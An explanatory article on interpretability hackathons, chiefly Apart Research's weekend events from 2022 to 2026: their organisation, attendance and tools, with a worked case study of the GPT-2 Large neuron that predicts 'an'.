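# Interpretability Hackathons and Weekend Research Sprints

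## What interpretability hackathons are and how they began

An interpretability hackathon is a two- or three-day event in which small teams try to work out how a neural network does something, then submit a short research report, usually with code. The goal is a finding, such as that a particular part of a language model does a particular job, rather than the software prototype that ordinary hackathons produce. The best-known series is the Alignment Jams, which the AI safety organisation Apart Research started in 2022 and later renamed Apart Sprints.

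Esben Kran, a former chief executive of Apart, advertised the first interpretability event in *Join the interpretability research hackathon* (2022). He aimed the advertisement mainly at mid-career professionals considering a move into AI safety, but anyone could come, including people who did not write code. Participants in the previous hackathon had worked 17 hours on average, though a couple had worked only a few hours. Not all participants were beginners. On the entry form for one of the winning projects of January 2023, Miller and Neo gave their career stages as alignment engineer and third-year undergraduate.

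In a November 2025 funding appeal, Apart Research said it had about four full-time staff and described a three-stage programme. Participants start with a 48-hour hackathon, and selected teams then get mentoring and develop their projects further in the Studio (four to six weeks) and the Fellowship (four to six months). At each stage, Apart selects people based on what they have produced so far. Interpretability is only one of its subjects, and LessWrong's *Apart Research* page also lists write-ups of hackathons on AI testing, democracy and the oversight of AI systems.

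### The parts of a language model

Most entries belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Neel Nanda, a researcher who gave the opening talks at several of the hackathons, compares it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. The survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines it similarly, as reverse-engineering a model's computation into mechanisms that people can understand.

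The model is usually a transformer, the design behind modern language models. One example is enough to introduce its parts. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary".

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 splits "nappies" into three tokens, "n", "app" and "ies". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2. Each layer adds its results to the list at each position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the number that a part of the network produces for a given input, so the same part might have an activation of 3 on one sentence and almost 0 on another.

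Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text: in the example, certain heads carry the name "Mary" forward to the last position, where the model has to predict the next word. The MLP handles one position at a time and consists of neurons, single units that each have an input vector *w*_in and an output vector *w*_out. If the residual stream at some position is *r*, the neuron's activation is

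*a* = *f*(*w*_in · *r*),

where *f* is a simple non-linear function, and the neuron then adds *a* × *w*_out to the stream. One neuron in a tiny model of Nanda's has a high activation on the word "the" when it follows "love", in what seem to be the comments on arts and crafts blogs.

After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a score for how well that token would fit next. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

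*p*_i = exp(*z*_i) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j).

If the logit for "Mary" is 2 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about 7.4 (*e*²) times the probability it gives "John".

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. Researchers have traced a circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

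One way to establish this is ablation, removing a component's contribution, for example by replacing its output with zero or an average, and seeing what changes. If a researcher ablates the heads that copy "Mary" and the logit for "Mary" drops, those heads were contributing to it. However, the size of the drop can be misleading because other heads in GPT-2 partly take over when the copying heads are removed.

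Activation patching is more selective. The researcher takes two prompts with different answers, such as the sentence above and a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right continuation is "John". They then run the model on both, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the prediction moves from "John" towards "Mary". A large shift suggests that this activation carries the information that separates the two prompts. Because the researcher has intervened in the computation, this is better evidence of a cause than seeing that a neuron is active at the right moment. But it comes from only one pair of prompts, and the result may not hold for other sentences.

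### Why a weekend could be enough

For this work, a team has to be able to read and overwrite a model's activations, which is impossible through a company's interface that returns only text. Teams can do both with GPT-2 because anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on the free graphics processors of Google Colab, a service for writing and running code in a browser.

Outsiders lacked convenient software. Nanda had worked on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which had an internal tool for exploring its models. In the TransformerLens readme, Nanda recalls leaving, trying to do independent research and growing "extremely frustrated" with the publicly available tools, because there was plenty of good software for using or training models but very little for looking inside them. Nanda then created a library called EasyTransformer, which participants used in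 November 2022 and which is now called TransformerLens. It loads GPT-2 and similar models and lets the user inspect and edit their activations. A team could start from a working demonstration and change a few lines instead of spending Saturday writing setup code.

Two more aids were available by the January 2023 hackathon. Nanda's website Neuroscope shows the texts that most activate each neuron in a range of language models. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a series of posts that grades problems by difficulty. Nanda promoted the list heavily and told an audience of relative newcomers that the talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* was partly an advertisement for it. The list saved beginners from having to find a question that was both open and small enough, which can easily take a whole weekend.

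Nanda wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* (2023) for the participants, and how much it suggests a team could achieve depends on the kind of project. Browsing Neuroscope for neurons with an interesting pattern takes little coding and hardly any knowledge of transformers. Training a small model on an artificial task, such as a simple algorithm, offers the best chance of a complete explanation, because the researcher already knows what the model is supposed to compute. The library also offered twelve toy language models of one to four layers, and Nanda expected teams studying these to make progress but not to finish.

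In the guide, Nanda warned more bluntly about superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Teams can study it in models even simpler than the toy language models, but Nanda cautioned that it is easy to find something attractive there that has no bearing on real models. Nanda also acknowledged that two days were not enough to learn the prerequisites. Nanda advised participants to choose a problem and look things up when stuck, and added that someone who spent the whole weekend learning and produced nothing would still have had "a great hackathon".

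### The events, 2022 to 2026

Apart's first hackathon began on 30 September 2022. Its announcement, *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* (2022), invited people to study language models without looking inside them, by varying the prompts and recording the answers, as a cognitive psychologist studies a person. The organisers said they chose this topic because it gives qualitative results very quickly and because most people can contribute, since the subject is language.

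The first interpretability hackathon came six weeks later. It ran from 11 to 13 November 2022, online and at local sites including London, Aarhus and Tallinn, according to its Alignment Jam page. The second, on mechanistic interpretability, started on 20 January 2023 and accepted entries until early on Monday 23 January, according to its own Alignment Jam page. By then the format had spread to 11 locations besides the online event, according to Apart's write-up of the results, *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits* (2023).

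The next edition took place from 14 to 16 April 2023. Sources count it differently. Apart called it "interpretability hackathon 2.0", but the invitation, *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* (2023), describes it as the third time working with Nanda. *AI safety Hackathon*, Lausanne AI Alignment's page for a local site in Switzerland, lists it as the seventh event in the whole Alignment Jam series.

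In 2024 the interpretability events became more specialised, and Apart ran them with partners who had a method or product to try out. On 1 and 2 June, after an opening talk on 31 May, participants met online and in Berkeley to work on computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of the structure in a process that generates data. The research group Simplex organised the event with support from Apart and PIBBSS, a research fellowship programme. According to the invitation, *Join our Computational Mechanics Hackathon* (2024), Simplex had recently found that a transformer trained to predict the next token represents the changing probabilities of the hidden states of the process that generates its data. These probabilities form a geometric, sometimes fractal, pattern in the residual stream. Simplex wanted participants to work on its list of follow-up questions.

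The partner in November 2024 was Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon@EPFL* (2024), the listing for the Lausanne site, dates the event to 22–24 November, and *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, from the Groningen student-city group AISIG, lists tracks for research on features, for tools and for visualisation. Instead of starting from single neurons in GPT-2, as in 2022, teams could use Goodfire's software to work with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a larger set of components that are often easier to interpret. *Apart Hackathon* (2024) used such features to try to tell safe prompts from adversarial ones, which are written to draw harmful output from a model.

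In 2025, Apart held a hackathon with another company, Martian, which builds routers that select which language model should answer a query. Trajectory Labs listed the Toronto site as the *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*. The event probably ran from 30 May to 1 June, when Apart Research held the same kind of weekend in San Francisco.

Training programmes and student groups have also adopted the format. ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp of four to five weeks for people who want to work on AI safety, held an interpretability hackathon with Apart in London on 13 and 14 September 2025, during its sixth round. The event ran from noon to six each day and was open to people from outside the bootcamp. According to the listing, some programming experience would help, but no research background was needed. Cornell AI Alignment ran a more modest event, the *AI Interpretability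 Mini-Hackathon*, where participants set out to replicate a published paper on truthfulness in language models. They did this by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, on Google's model Gemma 3 270M, using a notebook and instructions from the organisers. This exercise was closer to a laboratory class than to open research, and perhaps a more realistic use of a few hours.

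Other groups concluded that newcomers needed more than a weekend. EleutherAI, an open research community, had no way to bring in the people without research experience who arrived on its server wanting to contribute, so it set up a hackathon-style summer programme with 12 projects, some on interpretability. *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* describes a server started for a similar reason. One interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, was the first choice of 46 applicants, many more than it could take.

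Victor Levoso, González and Lonsberry entered the January 2023 hackathon as a team and built a live tool for looking at neurons. Levoso later announced the most recent event on the list, *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026), independently of Apart for 5–7 June 2026. The plan included a chat server, a page for uploading entries and a public vote, with no prizes.

### What the organisers set out to test

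Apart presented its first hackathon as an experiment on the format. In the September 2022 announcement, the organisers said they wanted to find out whether such weekends yield real research results and ideas, add to participants' research experience, and offer a scalable way for people to join the alignment community. By November 2025 Apart had shifted its emphasis, and in its funding appeal it introduced the hackathons first of all as a way to "filter for talent".

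A hackathon can achieve one of these aims without the others. A team may learn a lot from a result that turns out to be wrong, and a correct result may come from people who already knew how to do research. The weekend can also bring capable people to the organisers' attention even if it teaches nobody anything. Many entries and happy participants are possible in all of these cases, so they are weak evidence of whether the hackathons trained researchers, produced knowledge, did both, or did neither.

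## How a weekend event is run

The first interpretability hackathon opened at 6 p.m. Central European Time on Friday 11 November 2022. The organisers introduced the starter code, and Nanda gave a 90-minute talk on studying transformers with EasyTransformer. Participants then split into teams and began work at 7:30, with a free dinner provided. By 2 p.m. on Sunday, each team had to submit a PDF report discussing its findings in the context of AI safety. Participants and judges spent the next four hours rating the entries. The winners presented their projects at the awards ceremony, which started at 6 p.m. and was followed by dinner at 7. Prizes totalled $2,200.

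Apart advertised 48 hours of research on the Alignment Jam page, but teams had 42 and a half hours, including two nights, between the start of work and the deadline. The timetable suited Europe much better than America. The deadline fell on Sunday at 8 a.m. at the Atlanta site and 5 a.m. in California, so American teams lost most of the last day. For the January 2023 event, Apart accepted entries until early Monday morning in Europe, which is Sunday evening in California. In a later invitation, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, the organisers kept the Monday deadline and moved the awards to the following week.

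Apart allowed teams of one to six people in November and two to six in January, but it does not seem to have enforced the limits. The top four January entries listed in *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits* include one by Michelle Lo alone and one by nine people.

Many participants arrive without a team, and Apart tried several ways of matching them. Kran later advised other organisers that the best way was to have people share project ideas online before the weekend and form teams around those, which worked better than matching by background. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026), the hub's main organiser reports not having published who was coming or what they wanted to build, so forming teams on Friday was confusing. One of the strongest participants dropped out, partly because there was no good way to find good collaborators.

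Apart linked to a list of small projects for people without an idea, such as reconstructing a model's input from its activations. By January they also had Nanda's list of 200 problems. In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, Nanda thought participants should be able to make progress on any problem graded A for difficulty and perhaps on one graded B, and told them not to be paralysed by the number of choices.

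### From sign-up to entry

For the November 2022 hackathon, 147 people signed up and about 70, just under half, submitted something. The organisers counted 25 entries, an average of just under three people per entry. The dropout rate had been almost the same at the preceding hackathon, on language models, although the organisers had asked people to sign up only if they really expected to come.

Sites of a much larger Apart hackathon on general AI safety in June 2026 had similar losses. In Bogotá, 179 people applied for roughly 40 places. The organiser accepted about 60, expecting some to drop out, and 33 came. AI Safety México, which ran sites in Mérida and Guadalajara, did somewhat better.

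| Event | Signed up or accepted | Took part | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2022 | 29 | 15 | 7 |
| Interpretability, November 2022 | 147 | about 70 (submitters only) | 25 |
| Bogotá site, June 2026 | about 60 | 33 | 11 |
| Mexican sites, June 2026 | 106 | 65 | 19 |

Most of the dropout in Bogotá happened before work started. About 27 accepted applicants never appeared, and eight of the 33 who came did not submit a report. The November 2022 figures do not separate people who stayed away from people who tried and gave up, so the missing 77 are not necessarily failed projects. Many of them probably never began, since signing up online was free and took a minute or two.

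### What fits into 17 hours

Participants in the language model hackathon worked an average of 17 hours during the 44-hour event, according to Kran's *Results from the language model hackathon* (2022). Those who spent only a few hours had joined on Saturday, and one person won a prize while also attending a retreat. Apart used these cases to reassure busy people that they could attend for part of the weekend.

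If the November participants put in similar hours, a team of three had about 50 hours of work between them, or a little more than one person's working week. In that time they had to learn the software, find a question, run the experiments and write the report. The 17 hours come from an event where people mostly typed prompts into a model, so the interpretability participants may have worked more or less than that.

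Fifty hours is enough for a narrow question about a model and a behaviour that other people have already studied. One November team started from the known GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which backup heads take over when a researcher ablates the heads that copy the name. The team asked whether the backup heads still take over when the ablation is done differently. The task, model, circuit and method already existed, so the team only had to vary one step. Finding a new circuit in a large model and checking it on other tasks would be a much bigger job. Nanda wrote in the guide that looking for a known circuit in other models may not go as deep, but he thought it was easier to make progress that way.

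Kran has also argued against making the events shorter or longer. Apart's few one-day events never worked very well, except for brainstorming. When given three weeks, people spent less time on their projects than they would have in a weekend, and those with weekday jobs stayed away because they expected to lose to people with more free time. Kran also observed that teams often had no working code, or even no idea, on Sunday morning and then won the top prize.

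A team can spend most of the weekend discarding ideas and still win with experiments run in less than a day. Under the November 2022 timetable, it would have had about three hours for them. Readers have less reason to trust such a result because the team has little time to repeat it on a second model or look for mistakes.

### Starter code and people who cannot code

Apart Research supplied notebooks and templates, which it still lists on its GitHub page as "interpretability-starter". Kran wants participants to be able to produce something worth submitting by copying the code and typing two commands, or by walking through a notebook. Small changes then make the project original. Kran says participants rarely, if ever, handed in the template unchanged.

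Hackathon teams normally borrow most of their code. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021) traced the code in 22,183 projects from hackathons of all kinds and found that teams had created only about 9% of it during the event. Most of the reused code came from packages and frameworks. A weekend interpretability project that only adds a few cells to Nanda's demonstration notebook is therefore not unusual in how much it borrows.

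Ready-made code influences which questions people ask. A team with a notebook for inspecting attention heads in GPT-2 will tend to study those heads. The team can also produce a convincing plot without understanding what the function behind it computes. Nanda recommended copying from the demonstrations as much as possible and going through them properly only when stuck. This is sensible advice for a weekend, but it means some teams will not notice when they have misused a method.

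Apart also invited people who could not code. The organisers suggested that they explain existing research to a wider audience or study how well people understand visualisations of a model's attention. Taking part without coding had been easier at the language model hackathon, where four participants wrote 123 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from GPT-3 and scored each on eight parameters, which a team can do with a spreadsheet. The central experiments in interpretability require changing a model's activations, so someone in the team has to program, while the others can help with reading, choosing examples and writing.

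Open entry brings in people from other fields, but they need more teaching. Many participants at the Mexican sites arrived expecting to build a product. The organisers found this out during a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day, early enough for mentors to steer teams towards research questions. The group SAIL avoided this problem at *Hack your way into LLMs*, its interpretability hackathon in Lausanne in May 2026, by requiring participants to be fluent in PyTorch, the software library in which researchers write most neural networks.

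### Online rooms and local sites

The language model hackathon had one local site, and everyone else took part through GatherTown, a website where people move small figures around a virtual room. In November 2022 there were five sites, in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. In January 2023 there were 11, but the number of entries fell from 25 to 15. Fourteen of the 15 January entries list a location. Six came from online teams and eight from six of the sites, so at least four of the 11 sites appear to have submitted no entries.

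An online event costs little to expand and lets people join from anywhere. People who attended the Bogotá site in person most often said they wanted to meet people, find teammates, concentrate better and have mentors in the room. But the best technical mentors were available only online, and technical teams told the organiser they needed more help on site. The internet connection was unreliable, so participants used their own mobile data. They also paid for their own graphics processors because the organiser had not secured any computing credits.

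Kran listed several things that Apart changed after the language model hackathon:

- The organisers had presented the opening talk at the local site while sharing the screen to GatherTown. This worked for people who were watching live, but they could not record it for those who joined later. For November they moved the talk to Discord, a chat service.
- Questions, requests for help and the search for teammates also moved to Discord, because GatherTown handled them badly. The virtual room stayed open as a place to work.
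- Kran concluded that organisers should walk around the virtual room and talk to the groups, as they would in a building, and that a volunteer should always be there. Apart had done too little of this.
- The room should be slightly too small. Kran removed half the chairs just before the opening talks and found that the event felt much more personal.

At the ARENA hackathon in September 2025, participants had to arrange their computing credits beforehand because the provider, Lambda, did not process requests at weekends. The event had 12 scheduled hours over two days, fewer than the 17 hours that participants averaged in 2022.

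### Set topics and sponsors' tools

In November 2022, teams could study almost any interpretability topic. Entries covered GPT-2, a speech recognition model, image classifiers and a network that plays Connect Four. This freedom suits people who arrive with their own idea, but others spend part of their 17 hours looking for one. Judges also have to compare projects that have little in common.

SAIL gave teams of five a prepared dataset of adversarial prompts, five coding models and a choice of two tasks. They could either detect from a model's activations that it was about to comply with a harmful request, or find which parts of the input made it more likely to comply. Teams did not have to spend part of the weekend looking for a question, but they were limited to these two tasks.

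Apart's November 2024 event with Goodfire lay somewhere in between. Teams picked their own projects, but worked with the company's tool, an interface to the features of a sparse autoencoder. The reason for using such features is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites the model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains the method for Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. If *x* is the list of activations in the residual stream at layer 19, the autoencoder computes

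*h* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *h* + *b*_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *h* is the activation of one feature, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from the features. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + β Σ_i |*h*_i|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by β, penalises having many active features. To steer the model, a user changes one entry of *h*, converts the list back into activations, adds what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and runs the model from there.

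With the tool, teams did not have to train an autoencoder, which would have been a poor use of a weekend, and they could work on a much larger model than GPT-2. Goodfire had also labelled the features automatically by giving the language model Claude examples of text that activated a feature and asking what they had in common. But the labels were least reliable for many of the most influential features. These often activated on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude described the token instead of the information the feature carried about the context.

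When steering models, Goodfire found that changing some features had a clear effect while changing very similar ones did little or nothing, and that suppressing a behaviour often required turning down several near-duplicate features. A team that turned off one feature and saw no change therefore could not conclude that the feature was irrelevant.

The project in *Apart Hackathon* depended less on the feature labels. The team trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on feature activations from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The classifier separated adversarial prompts from safe ones and successful attacks from failed ones, though the team stresses that two days' work needs further validation. The feature labels matter only for explaining what the classifier relies on, so wrong labels would not change its accuracy.

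A sponsor may have interests other than the research. Goodfire's event invited new tools and dashboards as well as research on features, and such tools are useful to a company selling an interpretability product. AISIG's *Hackathon*, the listing for the Groningen site, advertised two experts, Nanda and Tom McGrath. It introduced McGrath as a co-founder of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, but he had also led Goodfire's work on the Llama autoencoder.

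Teams also came to depend on the company's software. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated its autoencoder demo and API, so code from the 2024 weekend may no longer run as written. Anyone can now download the autoencoders behind the API, which Goodfire released in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and recompute the features, but they would still have to rewrite the code. A 2022 entry on GPT-2, by contrast, used a model and a library that anyone could download from the start.

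## A weekend project step by step: the neuron that predicts "an"

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, who won the January 2023 hackathon, asked how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the next word, as in "a pear" and "an apple". GPT-2 produces one token at a time, so it writes the article before the noun. If it gets the article right more often than chance, some part of the network must already carry information about the noun.

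Miller and Neo found a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that pushes the model towards "an". This explains only the last step of this choice, and they acknowledged in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), the blog post they wrote after the weekend, that they still had no full answer.

### Finding a prompt

The team first needed a prompt for which the model's top prediction was " an" (the space is part of the token). This was surprisingly hard, so they switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters instead of 124 million and 36 layers instead of 12. Miller and Neo suspected that smaller models default to " a" because it is more common.

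The prompt that finally worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a 64% probability of coming next. Without the pear sentence, the model made other predictions, such as "picked up".

For activation patching, Miller and Neo also needed a prompt with a different answer, so they replaced "apple" with "lemon", and the model predicted " a". Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the altered version the corrupted prompt. Miller and Neo modelled the pair on the research about Mary and John, where the two possible answers are also known in advance.

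This makes the task easier than the general question. The word "apple" is already in the text, so the model only has to carry information forward from it, rather than come up with a noun.

### The logit lens

To decide where to look, Miller and Neo used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). GPT-2 computes its logits by comparing the final state of the residual stream with a list of numbers for each token. The logit lens makes the same comparison after an earlier layer. If *r*_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and *e*_t is the list for token *t*, then

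logit_ℓ(*t*) = *e*_t · norm(*r*_ℓ),

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its real output. The result is roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 is given the GPT-3 paper's abstract up to "an aut". The top guess in the middle layers is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and in later layers it becomes "oregressive", for "autoregressive". Nostalgebraist suggested that the middle layers make sense because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and because training penalises large weights, which favours small changes to the prediction at each layer.

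Nostalgebraist expected the activations to contain information that the lens does not show. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the lens also fails to give plausible predictions for some other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. This failure was less of a concern for Miller and Neo because nostalgebraist had developed the technique on GPT-2.

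They plotted logit(" an") − logit(" a") after each layer, using the apple prompt. Over roughly the first 30 layers the model moved towards " a", and after the MLP in layer 31 (counting from 0) it moved sharply towards " an". Miller and Neo interpreted this to mean that the earlier layers mostly work out that an article is needed, with " a" as the likelier guess, and that " an" becomes more likely only at layer 31.

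### Patching layers, then neurons

The jump shows where the preference for " an" appears, but not which parts of the model cause it. Miller and Neo therefore patched one layer's output at a time from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt and measured how far the prediction moved back towards " an". If *D* is logit(" an") − logit(" a"), the recovery is

recovery = (*D*_patched − *D*_corrupted) / (*D*_clean − *D*_corrupted).

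Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 1.2 on the apple prompt and −0.8 on the lemon prompt, and that patching one layer raises it from −0.8 to 0.2. Then

recovery = (0.2 − (−0.8)) / (1.2 − (−0.8)) = 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5,

or 50%. A recovery of 1 means that the patch restored the whole difference, 0 means that it had no effect, and a negative value means that it pushed the model further towards " a".

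The percentage does not show whether the model's answer changed. The answer did change in this example, because *D* went from negative to positive. But if *D* had been 0.5 on the apple prompt and −1.5 on the lemon prompt, a recovery of 50% would have raised *D* only to −0.5, and the model would still have ranked " a" above " an".

The results suggested that the last position, "picked", takes in information about "apple" at attention layer 26. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 also stood out, but the one in layer 0 was less interesting. Nanda's best guess, which Miller and Neo quote, is that GPT-2's first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token at the start. If so, patching it does little more than put "apple" back into the text.

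Miller and Neo then patched single neurons in layer 31. They could do this because the neurons within an MLP do not feed into one another. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer recovered 49%.

One neuron can do better than its whole layer because some of the layer's other neurons push the output in the opposite direction. Miller and Neo later called the rest of the layer "entirely unhelpful". That fairly describes the combined effect of those neurons, but some may have helped while others hurt, largely cancelling each other out.

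To repeat this in TransformerLens, a reader would load GPT-2 Large, run the apple prompt and store its activations. They would then run the lemon prompt once for each of the 5,120 neurons in layer 31, overwriting that neuron's activation with the stored value and recording *D*. Because the prompt is short, this should take only minutes on a single GPU.

### Testing the neuron on other text

The 50% comes from one pair of prompts. Neuroscope offered a first look at other text, showing 20 examples in which neuron 892 was most active just before " an". But these were the most extreme cases, and Miller and Neo wanted to see the whole range.

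They ran the model on pile-10k, a sample of about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. At each position they recorded the neuron's activation and whether " an" was the model's top prediction. They grouped the positions by activation into bins 0.2 wide and calculated how often " an" was the top prediction in each bin. The proportion rose with activation, although not smoothly, and above an activation of about 10 the top prediction was almost always " an".

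This shows that the model nearly always predicts " an" when the neuron is very active, but not how often it does so when the neuron is quiet. Miller and Neo thought the noise in the graph might mean that other mechanisms also contribute.

In the same sample, " an" was the top prediction only 1,500 times, although it occurred 12,000 times. Miller and Neo concluded that GPT-2 Large systematically under-predicts " an", which would explain why a suitable prompt was so hard to find. However, a model can rank " an" first less often than it occurs and still give it the right probability. If " the" has a 40% chance at some position and " an" has 30%, a perfectly calibrated model puts " the" first every time. A commenter also pointed out that the token " an" might begin a longer word, such as "antagonistic", so some of the 12,000 may not have been articles.

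### Congruence and the search for other neurons

The neuron's weights suggest how it works. GPT-2 uses the same embedding *e*_t to represent a token in its input and to calculate that token's logit in the output. If we ignore later layers and the final rescaling, a neuron that adds *a* × *w*_out to the residual stream therefore changes the logit of token *t* by

*a* × (*w*_out · *e*_t).

Miller and Neo call the dot product *w*_out · *e*_t the congruence of the neuron with the token. In another invented example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and a congruence of 0.5 adds 2 to the token's logit.

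Neuron 892 was much more congruent with " an" than any other neuron was, and " an" was the token it was most congruent with. It was also fairly congruent with "An", " An" and "an". This raised the possibility of finding similar neurons from the weights alone, without inventing a prompt for each one.

In their first search, Miller and Neo found the most congruent neuron for each token and picked the neurons with the largest lead over the runner-up. One of these was neuron 1921 in layer 28, the most congruent neuron for " though". Its graph on pile-10k was much messier than the one for " an" because the neuron also promotes " however", and the test counted a miss whenever the model predicted " however" instead.

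The second search required a match in both directions:

1. For each token, find the neuron with the highest congruence.
2. For each neuron, find the token with the highest congruence.
3. Keep only the pairs that appear on both lists.
4. Multiply the neuron's lead over the second-best neuron for that token by the token's lead over the second-best token for that neuron, and rank the pairs by the result.

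| Neuron | Token | How they found it | Result on pile-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, 892 | " an" | Patching | Clear but noisy |
| Layer 28, 1921 | " though" | First search | Messy |
| Layer 33, 4142 | "i" | Second search, highest score | Strong correlation |
| Layer 34, 4549 | "an" without a space | Second search, top five | Strong correlation |

In all of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token. But these were the best five from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about ordinary pairs. Miller and Neo asked whether congruence measures how strongly a neuron predicts a token and answered "We don't know." Several less congruent neurons could predict the token together, attention heads could predict it, or a later layer could cancel the neuron's effect.

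### What came from the weekend and what came later

The hackathon entry was narrower than the blog post. Neo uploaded *We Discovered An Neuron* 93 seconds before the deadline. Its abstract describes the prompt, patching one neuron after another, and a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that is largely responsible for predicting " an". According to the judges' feedback, the notebook also contained a form of ablation, a comparison of the residual stream with the neuron's input weights, and an investigation of how easily the model can be made to output "an". The team answered "Maybe" when asked whether they wanted to work towards publishing the project.

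The post appeared on 11 February 2023, 19 days after the deadline, and Miller and Neo describe it as a write-up and extension of their entry. The test on 10 million tokens and the work on congruence were probably part of the extension, since Nanda suggested in his feedback that they plot the neuron's activation on other text and check its direct effect on the logits. Miller and Neo therefore found the neuron and got the patching result during the weekend, but most of the evidence about how the neuron behaves on other text seems to have come in the following weeks.

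### Objections in the comments

One commenter worried about p-hacking, which here would mean trying many similar tasks and reporting the one that gave a neat result. Miller and Neo replied that they had no particular reason for choosing "a" and "an". It was the first task they investigated, and they kept going because they were excited to find that a single neuron did so much. They agreed that patching could only show the neuron's importance in this prompt, which was why they had also looked at a larger dataset and the weights.

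This is a good answer about the choice of task, because they tried many prompts to find one that made the model predict "an", not one in which a single neuron mattered. The selection still favours cases in which the model gives "an" an unusually high probability. A second pair of prompts, with different nouns and a different sentence, would have been a quick test of whether the 50% was typical, but the post reports patching results for only one pair.

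Another commenter asked why they used the dot product and not cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(*w*_out, *e*_t) = (*w*_out · *e*_t) / (‖*w*_out‖ ‖*e*_t‖).

The commenter was concerned that the length of *w*_out is partly arbitrary. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights would leave its effect on the model roughly the same. In the invented example, the activation would rise from 4 to 8 and the congruence would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The neuron would still add 2 to the logit, but it would look half as important judged by congruence.

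Miller and Neo replied that the dot product measures the effect on the logits. If two neurons' vectors point in the same direction as " an" but one is 100 times as long, the longer one has 100 times the impact. They accepted that they had not really looked at the input weights and suggested a score that accounts for them. The commenter added that the trade-off between input and output weights is not exact in GPT-2 because of its non-linear function. The penalty on large weights during training also favours input and output weights of similar size.

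The dot product is reasonable for neuron 892, since Miller and Neo also knew how active it was. The objection is more serious for the two searches, which ranked neurons by their output weights alone. A neuron with large output weights could rank first even if it is rarely active enough to matter.

The same commenter noticed that layer 31 seemed to add about 1.5 to the logit difference in the logit lens graph, while neuron 892 contributed only about 0.4, and asked where the other 1.1 came from. This was partly a misunderstanding, because the two numbers were not comparable. The logit lens graph showed logits, while the patching graphs showed the proportion recovered. Miller and Neo added an explanation of the scales.

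The logit lens makes layer 31 look responsible for the whole switch to " an", but patching that layer recovers only 49% of the difference between the two prompts. Miller and Neo were not sure why. They suggested that on the lemon prompt the MLP in layer 33 may add a lot to the logit for " a", and that patching layer 31 hardly changes this. They did not test the idea, so the rest of the difference remained unexplained.

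### What later work confirmed and changed

A commenter also asked which parts of the model activate these neurons. Miller and Neo had looked at this briefly for neuron 892. The residual stream began to line up with the neuron's input weights around layer 16, but no single layer stood out, so they did not pursue it.

Neo, Cohen and Barez studied what activates neurons of this kind in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which cites the "an" project and calls them "next-token neurons". To find them, they took the 40 neurons with the highest congruence scores in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each neuron, they selected the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They then calculated the dot product of each attention head's output with the neuron's input weights to see which heads were activating it.

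Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One head helped activate the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". Different heads can therefore activate the same neuron, depending on how the text uses the word it promotes.

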